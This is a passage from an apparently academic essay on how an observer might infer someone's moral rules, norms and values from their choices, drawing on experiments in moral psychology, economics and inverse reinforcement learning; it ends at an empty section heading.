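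Many people hold values that behave more like rules than like weights. *The price of your soul* uses the term "sacred values" for those that people resist trading off against others, particularly against money. Most people think it permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five. Adding up welfare would rank the options the same way in both cases, because the numbers of deaths are the same. Nichols and Mallon, in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found a similar difference in versions with little emotional force, which suggests that horror at pushing someone is not the whole explanation. They also found that people distinguish whether an act breaks a rule from whether it is wrong all things considered, so someone can accept a rule and still think it right to break it occasionally. An observer therefore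 has to learn separately what a rule covers and how strictly a person follows it.

### Learning what a rule covers

Suppose a child hears adults condemn people for breaking promises. She could infer a narrow rule, which forbids people to break their own promises. Or she could infer a wide rule, which also forbids them to let others break theirs, so the aim is to have as few broken promises as possible. If breaking one promise would stop five other people from breaking theirs, the narrow rule still forbids it, but the wide rule may require it.

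All the examples she has heard fit both rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that she can still choose rationally between them by using the size principle, which also helps to explain how people learn the meanings of words. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number. If the friend owns one die of each kind, she is 459 times as likely to have rolled the six-sided die as the ten-sided one, and the posterior probability that she rolled the six-sided die is 83%.

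The same reasoning applies to rules if each example is a random draw from the cases that break the rule. Suppose a narrow rule against causing some harm covers $N$ cases, and a wide rule against causing or allowing it covers $2N$. Any particular case of causing harm then has a probability of $1/N$ under the narrow rule and $1/2N$ under the wide one. After $n$ examples that all involve causing harm, the ratio of the likelihoods is:

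$$\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{wide})} = \left(\frac{1/N}{1/2N}\right)^{n} = 2^{n}$$

Five examples favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A learner who started with equal priors would then give the narrow rule a probability of 97%, and one who started out thinking the wide rule ten times as likely would still give the narrow rule 76%. But a single example of adults condemning someone for merely allowing the harm would eliminate the narrow rule, because that rule assigns the example a probability of zero.

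*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) extends this account to other features of moral rules. As May explains, it covers rules that forbid stealing only from members of one's own community, and rules that forbid harming someone intentionally but not as a foreseen side effect. Each of these narrow rules forbids only part of what a wider rule would forbid, so several examples of violations that all fall within that part favour the narrow rule.

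The figure of 32 to 1 depends on how the examples were selected. Suppose a teacher comments on everything that happens in a playground, and in the only five incidents that occur, one child hurts another. Both rules forbid all five acts, so the teacher's verdicts are equally likely under either rule and don't help the learner tell which is correct. Adults may also notice people causing harm more readily than people allowing it. If 90% of the violations they mentioned would be cases of causing harm even under the wide rule, five such examples would favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1. The teacher's silence can be better evidence. If she objects to every violation she sees, but said nothing when she saw a child stand by while another got hurt, that would be strong evidence against the wide rule even without the size principle.

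People seem to consider how a teacher chooses examples. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) examines what people infer about acts that no rule mentions. Participants who learned prohibitions tended to conclude that everything else was permitted, while those who learned permissions tended to conclude that everything else was forbidden. Both conclusions make sense if a teacher lists the exceptions and leaves the learner to infer the rest. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that other acts were permitted, but this tendency was weaker for acts that might be harmful.

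Other experiments suggest that learners start with strong expectations. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the earlier study by Nichols and colleagues needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer the narrow rule. If the narrow rule covers half as many cases as the wide rule, the size principle alone gives it a probability of only two thirds after one example. To be 95% confident after that example, a learner must have thought the narrow rule nine and a half times as likely as the wide rule before seeing it.

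Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn this prior, though it could be innate. On their account, most of the rules people encounter are narrow, so people form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like, and apply it to each new rule, much as the hierarchical model applies a group's average to each new member. They found that the bias shifts with the kinds of rules people have learned, which shows that experience can change the bias but does not establish that experience created it.

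A choice between a narrow and a wide rule is still a very small hypothesis class. May points out that parents tell children not to lie but rarely specify exceptions such as white lies, which children probably learn from experience and some deliberation. He also notes that people often wrong one another by omission, as when they don't repay debts, wash their dishes or remember birthdays. A full account would have to explain how people learn the wide rules against these omissions.

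A more basic problem for Nadia's neighbour is that the method needs labelled violations. The child hears which acts adults condemn, but the neighbour only sees what Nadia does. When she doesn't lie, he can't tell whether she decided against it or never thought of it. Even if he hears her condemn other people's lies, she may not apply the same rule to herself.

### Telling a norm from a desire

The neighbour may do better by watching many people at once. Suppose he visits a cafeteria abroad and sees a stranger carry her tray across the room to a return point. She may enjoy tidying up, or there may be a norm that everyone should do it. He cannot tell which from her behaviour alone, but a norm would influence everyone in the room, whereas her fondness for tidying would be no reason to expect others to do the same.

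Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a norm exists, and that each person independently has a 30% chance of wanting to return her tray. Anyone who wants to return her tray, or who is subject to a norm, returns it 90% of the time, and everyone else returns it 10% of the time. Without a norm, a random customer would therefore return her tray 34% of the time.

| Customers seen returning trays | Probability that a norm exists | Probability that the first customer wants to return her tray |
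|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The first customer's behaviour makes it more plausible both that there is a norm and that she wanted to act as she did. Each further customer who does the same strengthens the case for a norm. Since a norm would explain the first customer's behaviour, the observer then has less reason to think she wanted to act that way. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

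Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people reason like this. In their models, a norm may or may not exist, and two people each have their own desires. One person, the actor, either complies with the norm or doesn't. If he doesn't, the other, the judge, can object or stay silent. The judge's reaction is useful evidence because it comes from someone in a different position, but he might object only because of a personal desire, such as wanting a tray returned.

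Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how people think norms work. In the joint-effect model, a norm directly influences actions but not desires, which roughly matches Kant's distinction between duty and desire. In the desire-mediation model, a norm influences actions only by changing what people want, in line with Hume's view that only desires motivate action. The fully connected model allows both kinds of influence. They also tried a model without norms and one without desires.

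They recruited 200 people in the United States for two scenarios. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Some participants judged how likely the norm and the desires were in advance, or how likely each action would be given a particular norm and desire. The researchers used these answers to set the models' parameters. Other participants inferred the norm and the desires from the characters' actions. The last two columns below show the correlation between each model's inferences and these participants' inferences, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

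| Model | Does the norm affect desires? | Does the norm affect actions directly? | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | yes | yes | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | no | yes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | yes | no | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | no norm | no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | no desires | yes | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants combined evidence from both characters, as the models predict. They thought the norm was less likely after the actor ignored it, and more likely again if the judge objected.

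Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, and their best evidence comes from the answers they used to set the parameters. Participants thought people would be more likely to want to return their trays if a norm existed, which counts against the joint-effect model. They also thought a norm would change what people did even if their desires stayed the same, which counts against desire mediation. The correlations are less decisive. For littering, the fully connected model did best, and desire mediation overestimated how likely people judged the norm to be after seeing someone violate it. But for trays, the fully connected model did worse than both rivals and no better than the model with no norm.

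Tan and Ong suggest that participants may differ in how they think about norms, so averaging their answers hides which model each of them uses. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were also already certain that the norms existed, so seeing people comply could raise their estimates only a little. They recommend repeating the test in a setting so unfamiliar that people have no idea what its norms are.

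An observer who uses this method has to assume that desires vary independently unless a norm connects them. The observer can therefore mistake a shared desire or circumstance for a norm. If everyone in a café orders dessert, they probably all like dessert, and if everyone in the street opens an umbrella, it is probably raining. The observer can also miss a real norm. If Nadia is the only person in town who refuses to eat meat on principle, nobody else's behaviour supports a norm, so the observer will attribute her refusal to taste.

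### Giving when the gift may never happen

Economists often detect a motive by changing a price and seeing whether behaviour changes. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, look for duty by changing the probability that a decision takes effect. A donor receives an amount of money $\omega$ and writes down how much of it, $d$, to give to charity. With probability $\pi$ the decision takes effect. Otherwise the charity receives an amount $\kappa$, fixed in advance, and nobody learns what the donor wrote.

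If the donor cares only about outcomes, the value of writing down $d$ is:

$$V(d) = \pi\, u(\omega - d,\, d) + (1-\pi)\, u(\omega - \kappa,\, \kappa)$$

The second term does not contain $d$, so what she writes cannot affect it. Her best choice is the $d$ that maximises $u(\omega-d, d)$, and $\pi$ only multiplies that quantity. Lowering the probability reduces the expected cost and expected benefit of her gift in the same proportion. This holds whether she cares about her own money, the charity's income, equality or what the charity thinks of her.

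Chen and Schonger prove the result without assuming that people maximise expected utility, which they often don't. They need only the weaker assumption that an agent never prefers a gamble to another gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, by her own ranking. Suppose she would rather give 5 than 8 when her decision has a 90% chance of taking effect. The two gambles are identical in the other 10% of cases, so she must prefer the outcome of giving 5 to that of giving 8, and she will make the same choice at any other probability.

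A donor moved purely by duty doesn't change her gift when the probability changes either. Chen and Schonger describe her as putting duty absolutely first and considering outcomes only when several options satisfy it equally well. The probability affects neither her duty nor her choice among those options, because she makes that choice as the donor who cares only about outcomes would.

A donor with both motives makes trade-offs between them. In the simplest version, her value for $d$ is:

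$$V(d) = \pi f(\omega - d) + (1-\pi) f(\omega - \kappa) + b(d)$$

Here $f$ is the value of the money she keeps and $b$ is the value of having chosen rightly. She makes the choice whether or not it takes effect, so $\pi$ does not multiply $b$. As $\pi$ falls, doing her duty costs her less money on average, but the value of having done it stays the same. Suppose she has 20 francs and thinks she ought to give 10. Each franc she keeps is worth one unit to her, and giving $s$ francs less than she ought to reduces $b$ by $0.1s^2$ units. Her best gift is then $10 - 5\pi$ francs.

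| Donor's motive | Gift if certain to take effect | Gift at 50% | Gift at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (prefers to give 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duty first (ought to give 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

A change in the gift therefore shows that the donor has mixed motives, but a constant gift is ambiguous, because a donor with both motives also gives a constant amount if each motive alone would lead to the same gift. For some more complicated preferences, the gift can even fall as the probability falls.

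In Chen and Schonger's laboratory experiment, participants in Zurich decided how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. They sealed their decisions in anonymous envelopes, and the spin of a wheel determined which envelopes the experimenters opened and which they shredded unread. Participants gave 25% on average when the decision had a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect, and 38% when the chance was 3 in 16. The shredding was part of the design, but it left only 71 of the 264 participants' decisions to analyze. The difference between the two averages was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, although a test of medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

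In a larger online experiment, 902 participants could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. The average gift rose from 18% when the decision was certain to take effect to 27% when it had a 1% chance of taking effect. The trend was statistically significant, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation in what people gave. Chen and Schonger fitted a model like the one in the table above to these data and estimated that duty required a gift of about 25%. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same idea of what duty requires.

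The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that donors want the charity to receive a certain amount on average. As their decision became less likely to count, they would then choose to give more if the charity otherwise got nothing, but less if it otherwise got everything. In the laboratory, gifts rose in both cases, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34% respectively. The other explanation was that donors think less carefully about a decision that will probably not count and fall back on a generous rule of thumb. But laboratory participants spent about as long on the decision at either probability, and the time people spent did not predict how much they gave in either experiment.

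A concern for appearances is harder to rule out. Online, the experimenters saw every decision, including those that never took effect. Chen and Schonger expected motives connected with the experimenter to make the effect smaller there, but a wish to look generous could also produce it. A donor can impress the experimenter at any probability, and expects to give less money when the gift is unlikely to happen. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences*, study how far such motives make people look more dutiful than they are. They compare asking people for a single direct choice with asking them to choose at each of a list of prices. In their model, the direct question exaggerates people's generosity more than the price list does when they care little about reputation, and less when they care a lot. An experiment with donations that save lives found this reversal.

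If the envelope is shredded, no one else sees what the donor wrote, but she still remembers it. If she gives partly to think well of herself, writing a generous number in an envelope that will probably be destroyed lets her do so at little expected cost. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in principle, but either motive would make gifts rise as they become less likely to be carried out.

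Economists often ask participants to make many choices, then carry out only one, picked at random. If the effect is real, a person with a mixed motive would appear more generous in these experiments than if every choice counted. The same mechanism may partly explain why people who only imagined paying to prevent electric shocks said they would keep so little of the money.

### What each method leaves hidden

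The three methods need different evidence and confuse different motives.

| Method | Evidence | Main assumption | Motives it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules from examples | acts that others have condemned | the learner knows how the examples were selected | conviction and fear of disapproval |
| Inferring shared norms | several people's behaviour in one setting | desires vary independently unless a norm connects them | a shared norm and a shared taste; a private duty and a personal desire |
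| Varying the probability | decisions that may not take effect | the agent gets nothing she cares about from a decision that has no effect, except having done her duty | pure duty and pure concern for outcomes; duty and self-image |

Suppose Nadia would not lie under any circumstances, and that nobody else in town is so strict. Her neighbour might learn what she counts as a lie from the things she criticises, but not whether she would keep to the rule herself when doing so was hard. He would see other people tell white lies, infer that there is no norm against lying, and attribute her honesty to personal preference. The probability test was designed to find duty, but it would miss hers because she would refuse to lie at every probability, just as she would if she objected only to what lies do to people.

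The neighbour would also struggle to run that test on one person. Chen and Schonger gave each participant a single probability, because someone who sees two may think the experimenter expects two different answers. Their results therefore show that some people in the group have mixed motives, but not which people.

He would learn more by increasing what Nadia could gain from lying. If she still refuses when a lie would bring a gain of 20, then 200, then 2,000, he can rule out every weight too small to explain her refusals. He could never rule out a larger weight, however, and her rule could still be redescribed as one more outcome she values, such as never having lied.

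## Can different moral theories produce the same behaviour?

The neighbour cannot tell whether Nadia's refusal to lie comes from a rule or from a strong dislike of having lied. More observations would help if the two hypotheses predicted different choices in some situation. If they predict the same choice in every possible situation, they are not identifiable from her choices, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not single out one of them. This can happen even when the true hypothesis is in the class being considered. If two hypotheses give every choice the same probability, their likelihood ratio is one, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

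### Turning a duty into an outcome

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Consequentializing a rival theory means ranking outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the rival's verdicts. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. For a theory that prohibits breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, it becomes worse than any amount of any other harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly consequentialized theories hoping to keep the idea that we should bring about the best outcome while avoiding the conclusions that make utilitarianism hard to accept.

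The outcomes have to include who did what. Nadia's rule, like the narrow rule about promises, forbids her to tell one lie even to stop five other people from lying, so the ranking must place one lie of hers below five of theirs. The ranking may also have to depend on the time. If one lie today would prevent her from telling five tomorrow, a ranking that counted only her own lies would favour lying today, but a strict rule would still forbid it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* therefore describes the method as letting value vary with the agent and the time. An absolute rule against lying then becomes, roughly, an instruction to each agent to treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

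Dreier and Douglas Portmore suggest that the method works for every plausible moral theory. Brown disagrees, because his definition requires all agents to share one ranking, which excludes theories that give different people different aims. It also excludes theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because consequentialism always permits the best available option. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist the method.

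These limits don't help the neighbour much. He is modelling only Nadia, so he can accept a ranking that is hers alone. And in a dilemma she still has to do something, so her choice would not show him that she thought every option was wrong.

An observer can learn more when a principle depends on which options are available. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a guest who is too polite to take the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, she must take the small one. No fixed ranking of the slices fits both cases, because the medium slice would have to be at least as good as the small one in the first case and worse in the second. Softmax with a fixed value for each slice also fails, because it keeps the ratio between the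 probabilities of taking the medium and the small slice the same whether or not the big one is offered.

The neighbour could keep the ranking by treating "the medium slice when it is the biggest" as a separate outcome. But if he describes options so finely that none ever occurs twice, he can fit the ranking to any behaviour, and he can't use it to predict which slice will be chosen next.

### The same acts for different reasons

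Dietrich and List propose a format that records a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts. It has two parts: a list of the properties that matter in each situation, and a relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which. Together they determine what is permissible:

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

Here $[K]$ is the set of options available in situation $K$, and $N(x,K)$ is the set of properties of option $x$ that matter in $K$. The symbol $\trianglerighteq$ means "weighs at least as much as", and $R(K)$ is the set of permissible options. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. For the polite guest, the only property that matters is being the biggest slice on offer, and having that property counts against a slice.

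Suppose Nadia has to divide some sweets between two children. On an equality theory, only the gap between the shares matters, and smaller gaps are better. On a worst-off theory, only the smaller share matters, and it should be as large as possible.

| Options | Gaps | Smaller shares | Equality theory permits | Worst-off theory permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6, or 4 and 8 | 0 or 4 | 6 or 4 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
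| 5 and 7, or 2 and 10 | 2 or 8 | 5 or 2 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| 5 and 5, or 6 and 9 | 0 or 3 | 5 or 6 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 9 |

The theories agree whenever all the options divide the same total, because the gap then equals the total minus twice the smaller share. As in the dictator games, an observer can tell the theories apart only from choices in which the total varies, as it does in the last row.

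Some moral theories may give the same verdict in every case. Dietrich and List mention Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely converge, like climbers on different sides of one mountain. Dreier thinks it matters little which we choose among theories that permit exactly the same acts. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree, because a moral theory should also explain why acts are right. They compare the dispute to one in the philosophy of science, where instrumentalists want theories to fit the observations and realists also want to know which explanation is true. An observer can ignore the difference between theories that permit the same acts when predicting Nadia's choices, but not when trying to learn her principles.

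He may still have other evidence, such as regrets and explanations. Suppose Nadia gives each child 6 sweets and later learns that a bigger bag was on sale, which she would have had to split into 7 and 11. She has a reason to regret missing it if she holds the worst-off theory, but not if she holds the equality theory. Her explanations may also differ even when her choices never could. If she follows a rule, she may say that lying is wrong, whereas if she is avoiding an outcome, she may say that she couldn't bear to have lied. However, regrets and explanations are largely things people say, and the experiments with electric shocks showed that what people say can be far from what they do.

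### Sacrificing one to save several

People with very different moral outlooks can agree on the dilemma in which pushing a stranger in front of a train would save five people. A utilitarian would approve of pushing because five lives count for more than one. Someone who cares little about strangers and has no strong objection to killing might also approve. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that utilitarians and egoists both reject many conventional moral rules, so rejecting one such rule does not show impartial concern for everyone's good.

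Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who endorse these sacrifices show impartial concern elsewhere. In each of four online studies, participants in the United States read at least four dilemmas in which someone could save others by killing one person at close quarters. They said whether the sacrifice should be made and rated how wrong it would be. They also answered questions about themselves and about other moral issues. The table shows how these answers correlated with endorsing the sacrifice or, in study 4, with judging it less wrong.

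| Study | Participants | Other measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | psychopathic traits, such as lack of concern for losers | 0.29 |
| 1 | 194 | tolerance of business misconduct, such as padding expenses | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | agreement that only self-interested actions are rational | 0.16 |
| 2 | 283 | amount given to charity from an imaginary $100 bonus | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | identification with all of humanity | −0.10 (not significant) |
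| 3 | 190 | belief in duties to the foreign poor and future generations | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4 | 232 | judging it wrong to put oneself, family or country before the greater good | 0.04 (not significant) |
| 4 | 232 | real donation from a bonus of up to $1 | 0.10 (not significant) |

If endorsing the sacrifice expressed impartial concern, the last five correlations should be clearly positive, but none is. The measures of impartial concern did sometimes correlate with each other. In study 3, belief in duties to distant people had a correlation of 0.49 with the imaginary donation, so impartial concern does not seem too vague to measure. In study 2, participants also endorsed more sacrifices when they themselves would be among the people saved, which should make no difference to an impartial judge.

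The significant correlations are small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in donations, and it was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. The correlation of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.17, which is consistent with a weak link but not a strong one. The real donations are weak evidence for or against a link, since 41% of participants gave nothing and the questions about the greater good didn't predict donations either.

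Study 4 also had one result in the other direction. When the researchers split up the greater-good questions, people who judged the sacrifice less wrong were slightly more willing to put the greater good before family or country (a correlation of 0.16). When they controlled for psychopathic traits, the correlation fell to 0.11, which was not significant.

In the fitted models, people may endorse a sacrifice because they put a high weight on everyone's welfare or a low weight on not harming. The dilemmas set these two principles against each other, so they show only how the weights compare. A decision about giving to charity involves welfare but hardly involves harming, so an observer who sees both kinds of choice can begin to distinguish the two explanations. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later article by the same group, therefore proposes a model of utilitarian psychology with two dimensions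 instead of one.

### One policy, opposite values

Varied situations help only if the observer knows how an agent's values lead to her choices. The neighbour has assumed the softmax rule, but suppose he has to infer the choice rule too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function, the numerical statement of an agent's goals, from its behaviour over time. They divide the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns goals into actions. Together these produce a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

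$$p(R) = \pi$$

They then suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so he can predict everything the agent will ever do. The only question is what he can conclude about $R$. Suppose Nadia's policy is to keep every promise.

| How Nadia chooses | Reward for keeping a promise | Reward for breaking it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | keeps it |
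| takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | keeps it |
| keeps promises whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | keeps it |

In the second row, Nadia would rather break her promises but always fails to get what she wants. In the third, she wants nothing and just follows the policy. Each description fits her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, because the observer can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy.

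Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and an observer can resolve some others by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But new environments don't help here, because a full policy already covers them and all three descriptions reproduce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever someone trying to help Nadia does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

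When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. A common prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the program.

This prior does not favour the description we want. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy from them in one short step, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a programmer could build each one from the policy with a line or two of code. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so even if the observer found the true pair, a pair with the opposite values would be about as simple.

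The intended pair, by contrast, has to include information the policy lacks about which of the agent's choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of what people paid does not include the judgment that the digits should have made no difference. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. If such judgments took only 20 extra bits to describe, the prior would make the intended pair about a million times less probable than one of the simple pairs.

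Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the unwanted pairs are nearly as simple as possible if the programming language is reasonable. They argue informally that the intended pair is more complex, and present this as a conjecture. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

To select the intended pair, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that he cannot derive from her behaviour alone. One is that people tend to choose what serves their goals. The neighbour made this assumption when he took $\beta$ to be positive. If he reversed the sign of $\beta$ and of the value of every option, the softmax probabilities would stay the same, so he cannot use Nadia's choices to rule out reversed values. Another normative assumption is that a particular pattern, such as the effect of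 the irrelevant digits, is an error and not a preference. Because people often agree about who is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions.

Evidence about how an agent reaches decisions might also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet against Bob at poker. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is better. Both goals explain the call, although in this hand they are exact opposites. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, she would seem to want the money. If she estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half, she would seem to want him to win. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, which is much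 harder to establish for a human brain.

### Learning how people fall short

An observer could try to learn how people choose instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) introduces this idea with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes every lapse to random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who has learned that people usually underestimate how long things take can tell which explanation is right.

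Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents planned routes through small mazes, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. The agents included a perfect planner, five biased planners (such as a short-sighted one and an overconfident one), and a noisy version of each of the six. They then used the trained network to infer the rewards in new mazes. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

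| How the method models the agents | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| assumes perfect choices | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| assumes softmax noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| learns the planner first, from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| learns planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

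The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the method did not assume that the agents were competent, it predicted their moves best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Predictive accuracy, which earlier studies used to compare models of moral choice, is therefore not enough to show that a model has found the right values.

The two successful methods each relied on a normative assumption, either that the agents were nearly rational or that the observer already knew some of their goals. Both also assumed that an agent plans the same way in every maze, while real people may have different biases in different areas of life. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For the perfect agent without noise, the known-rewards method collected 86.9% of the reward, while an exact planning algorithm collected 98.1%. But the exact algorithm collected only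 8.7% when the same agent's choices were noisy.

It is harder to find cases where an agent's goal is already known in morality than in a maze. An observer can safely assume that a traveller running through an airport wants to catch a flight, and can therefore learn from her actions how she plans under pressure. To learn in the same way how Nadia falls short of her principles, the neighbour would need some cases where he already knew what they required.

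An agent's biases could even help an observer infer her preferences, if he knew what the biases were. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hazard whatever the rewards beyond it, so her choice provides no evidence about which reward she prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so her choice reveals her preference.

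### A broken promise

Suppose Nadia has promised to help her cousin move house on Saturday morning but stays in bed. She may care little about promises, or she may care a great deal about them and stay in bed out of weakness of will.

Suppose that, by her own values, a morning in bed is worth 2 units to her. On the low-weight hypothesis, keeping the promise is worth 1, so staying in bed is better by one unit and she breaks the promise 73% of the time. On the weak-will hypothesis, keeping the promise is worth 3, but on the morning itself the appeal of her bed doubles to 4. The difference is again one unit in favour of staying in bed, so she again breaks the promise 73% of the time. The probabilities of the two hypotheses therefore never change, however many such Saturdays the neighbour sees. The earlier proposal that judgment and action form a unity would rule out the weak-will hypothesis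 by giving weakness of will a prior probability of zero.

Choices made in advance can be more revealing. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Nadia's preferences might change in the same way between Thursday and Saturday. Suppose that on Thursday her cousin offers to drag her out of bed on the day. If she isn't tempted yet, then under the weak-will hypothesis keeping the promise is better by one unit, so she accepts with probability 73%. Under the low-weight hypothesis, she accepts with probability 27%. If she accepts on three such occasions, a neighbour who began with equal priors should be 95% confident that her will is weak.

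That conclusion depends on treating Thursday's choice as the one that expresses her values. Another observer might think that Saturday's choice reflects Nadia's real priorities, and that on Thursday she exaggerates how much she cares about promises. His account would fit the same choices. He might change his mind if she regretted staying in bed, but only if he assumed that regret is a better guide to her values than the choice she regrets.

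A refusal on Thursday is also ambiguous. Shah and colleagues distinguish sophisticated agents, who foresee temptation, from naive ones, who don't. In their mazes, the sophisticated agent took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing a small reward that would have tempted it to stop, while the naive agent stopped at the small reward and stayed there. If Nadia is naive, she may turn down her cousin's offer because she is sure she will get up on her own, and the neighbour would wrongly take her refusal as evidence that she doesn't care about promises.

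## Why can an observer become confident of the wrong principle?

More data normally makes an observer more confident, even when none of his hypotheses describes how the agent really chooses, which statisticians call misspecification. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the observer is considering. As he sees more choices, nearly all of the probability normally goes to the hypothesis closest to the truth, though that hypothesis may still be very inaccurate.

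"Closest" has an exact meaning here. It is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of choices:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P(x)$ is the real probability that the agent makes choice $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability of that choice under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. After $n$ independent choices of the same kind, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 are roughly the prior odds multiplied by:

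$$e^{\,n\,[D(P\|Q_2)\,-\,D(P\|Q_1)]}$$

Because $n$ is in the exponent, a small difference between two bad hypotheses eventually becomes near certainty about one of them.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit Berk with showing in the 1960s that the posterior shrinks to the closest point in the class. They add that, in smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, just as it does when the model is correct. But the width can be badly wrong. In their example, an observer estimating an average assumes that the observations have a variance of 1. If the true variance is 9, his estimate settles on the right average, but his 95% interval contains that average only 49% of the time, however much data he collects. If the true variance is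 below 1, his intervals are too wide.

The word "normally" is needed because the result depends on some technical conditions. When the model is correct, the prior usually only needs to give some probability to hypotheses very near the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that the corresponding condition is not enough when the model is wrong. With only a few hypotheses and many independent choices, though, the result follows from simple averaging.

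### Promises the observer did not record

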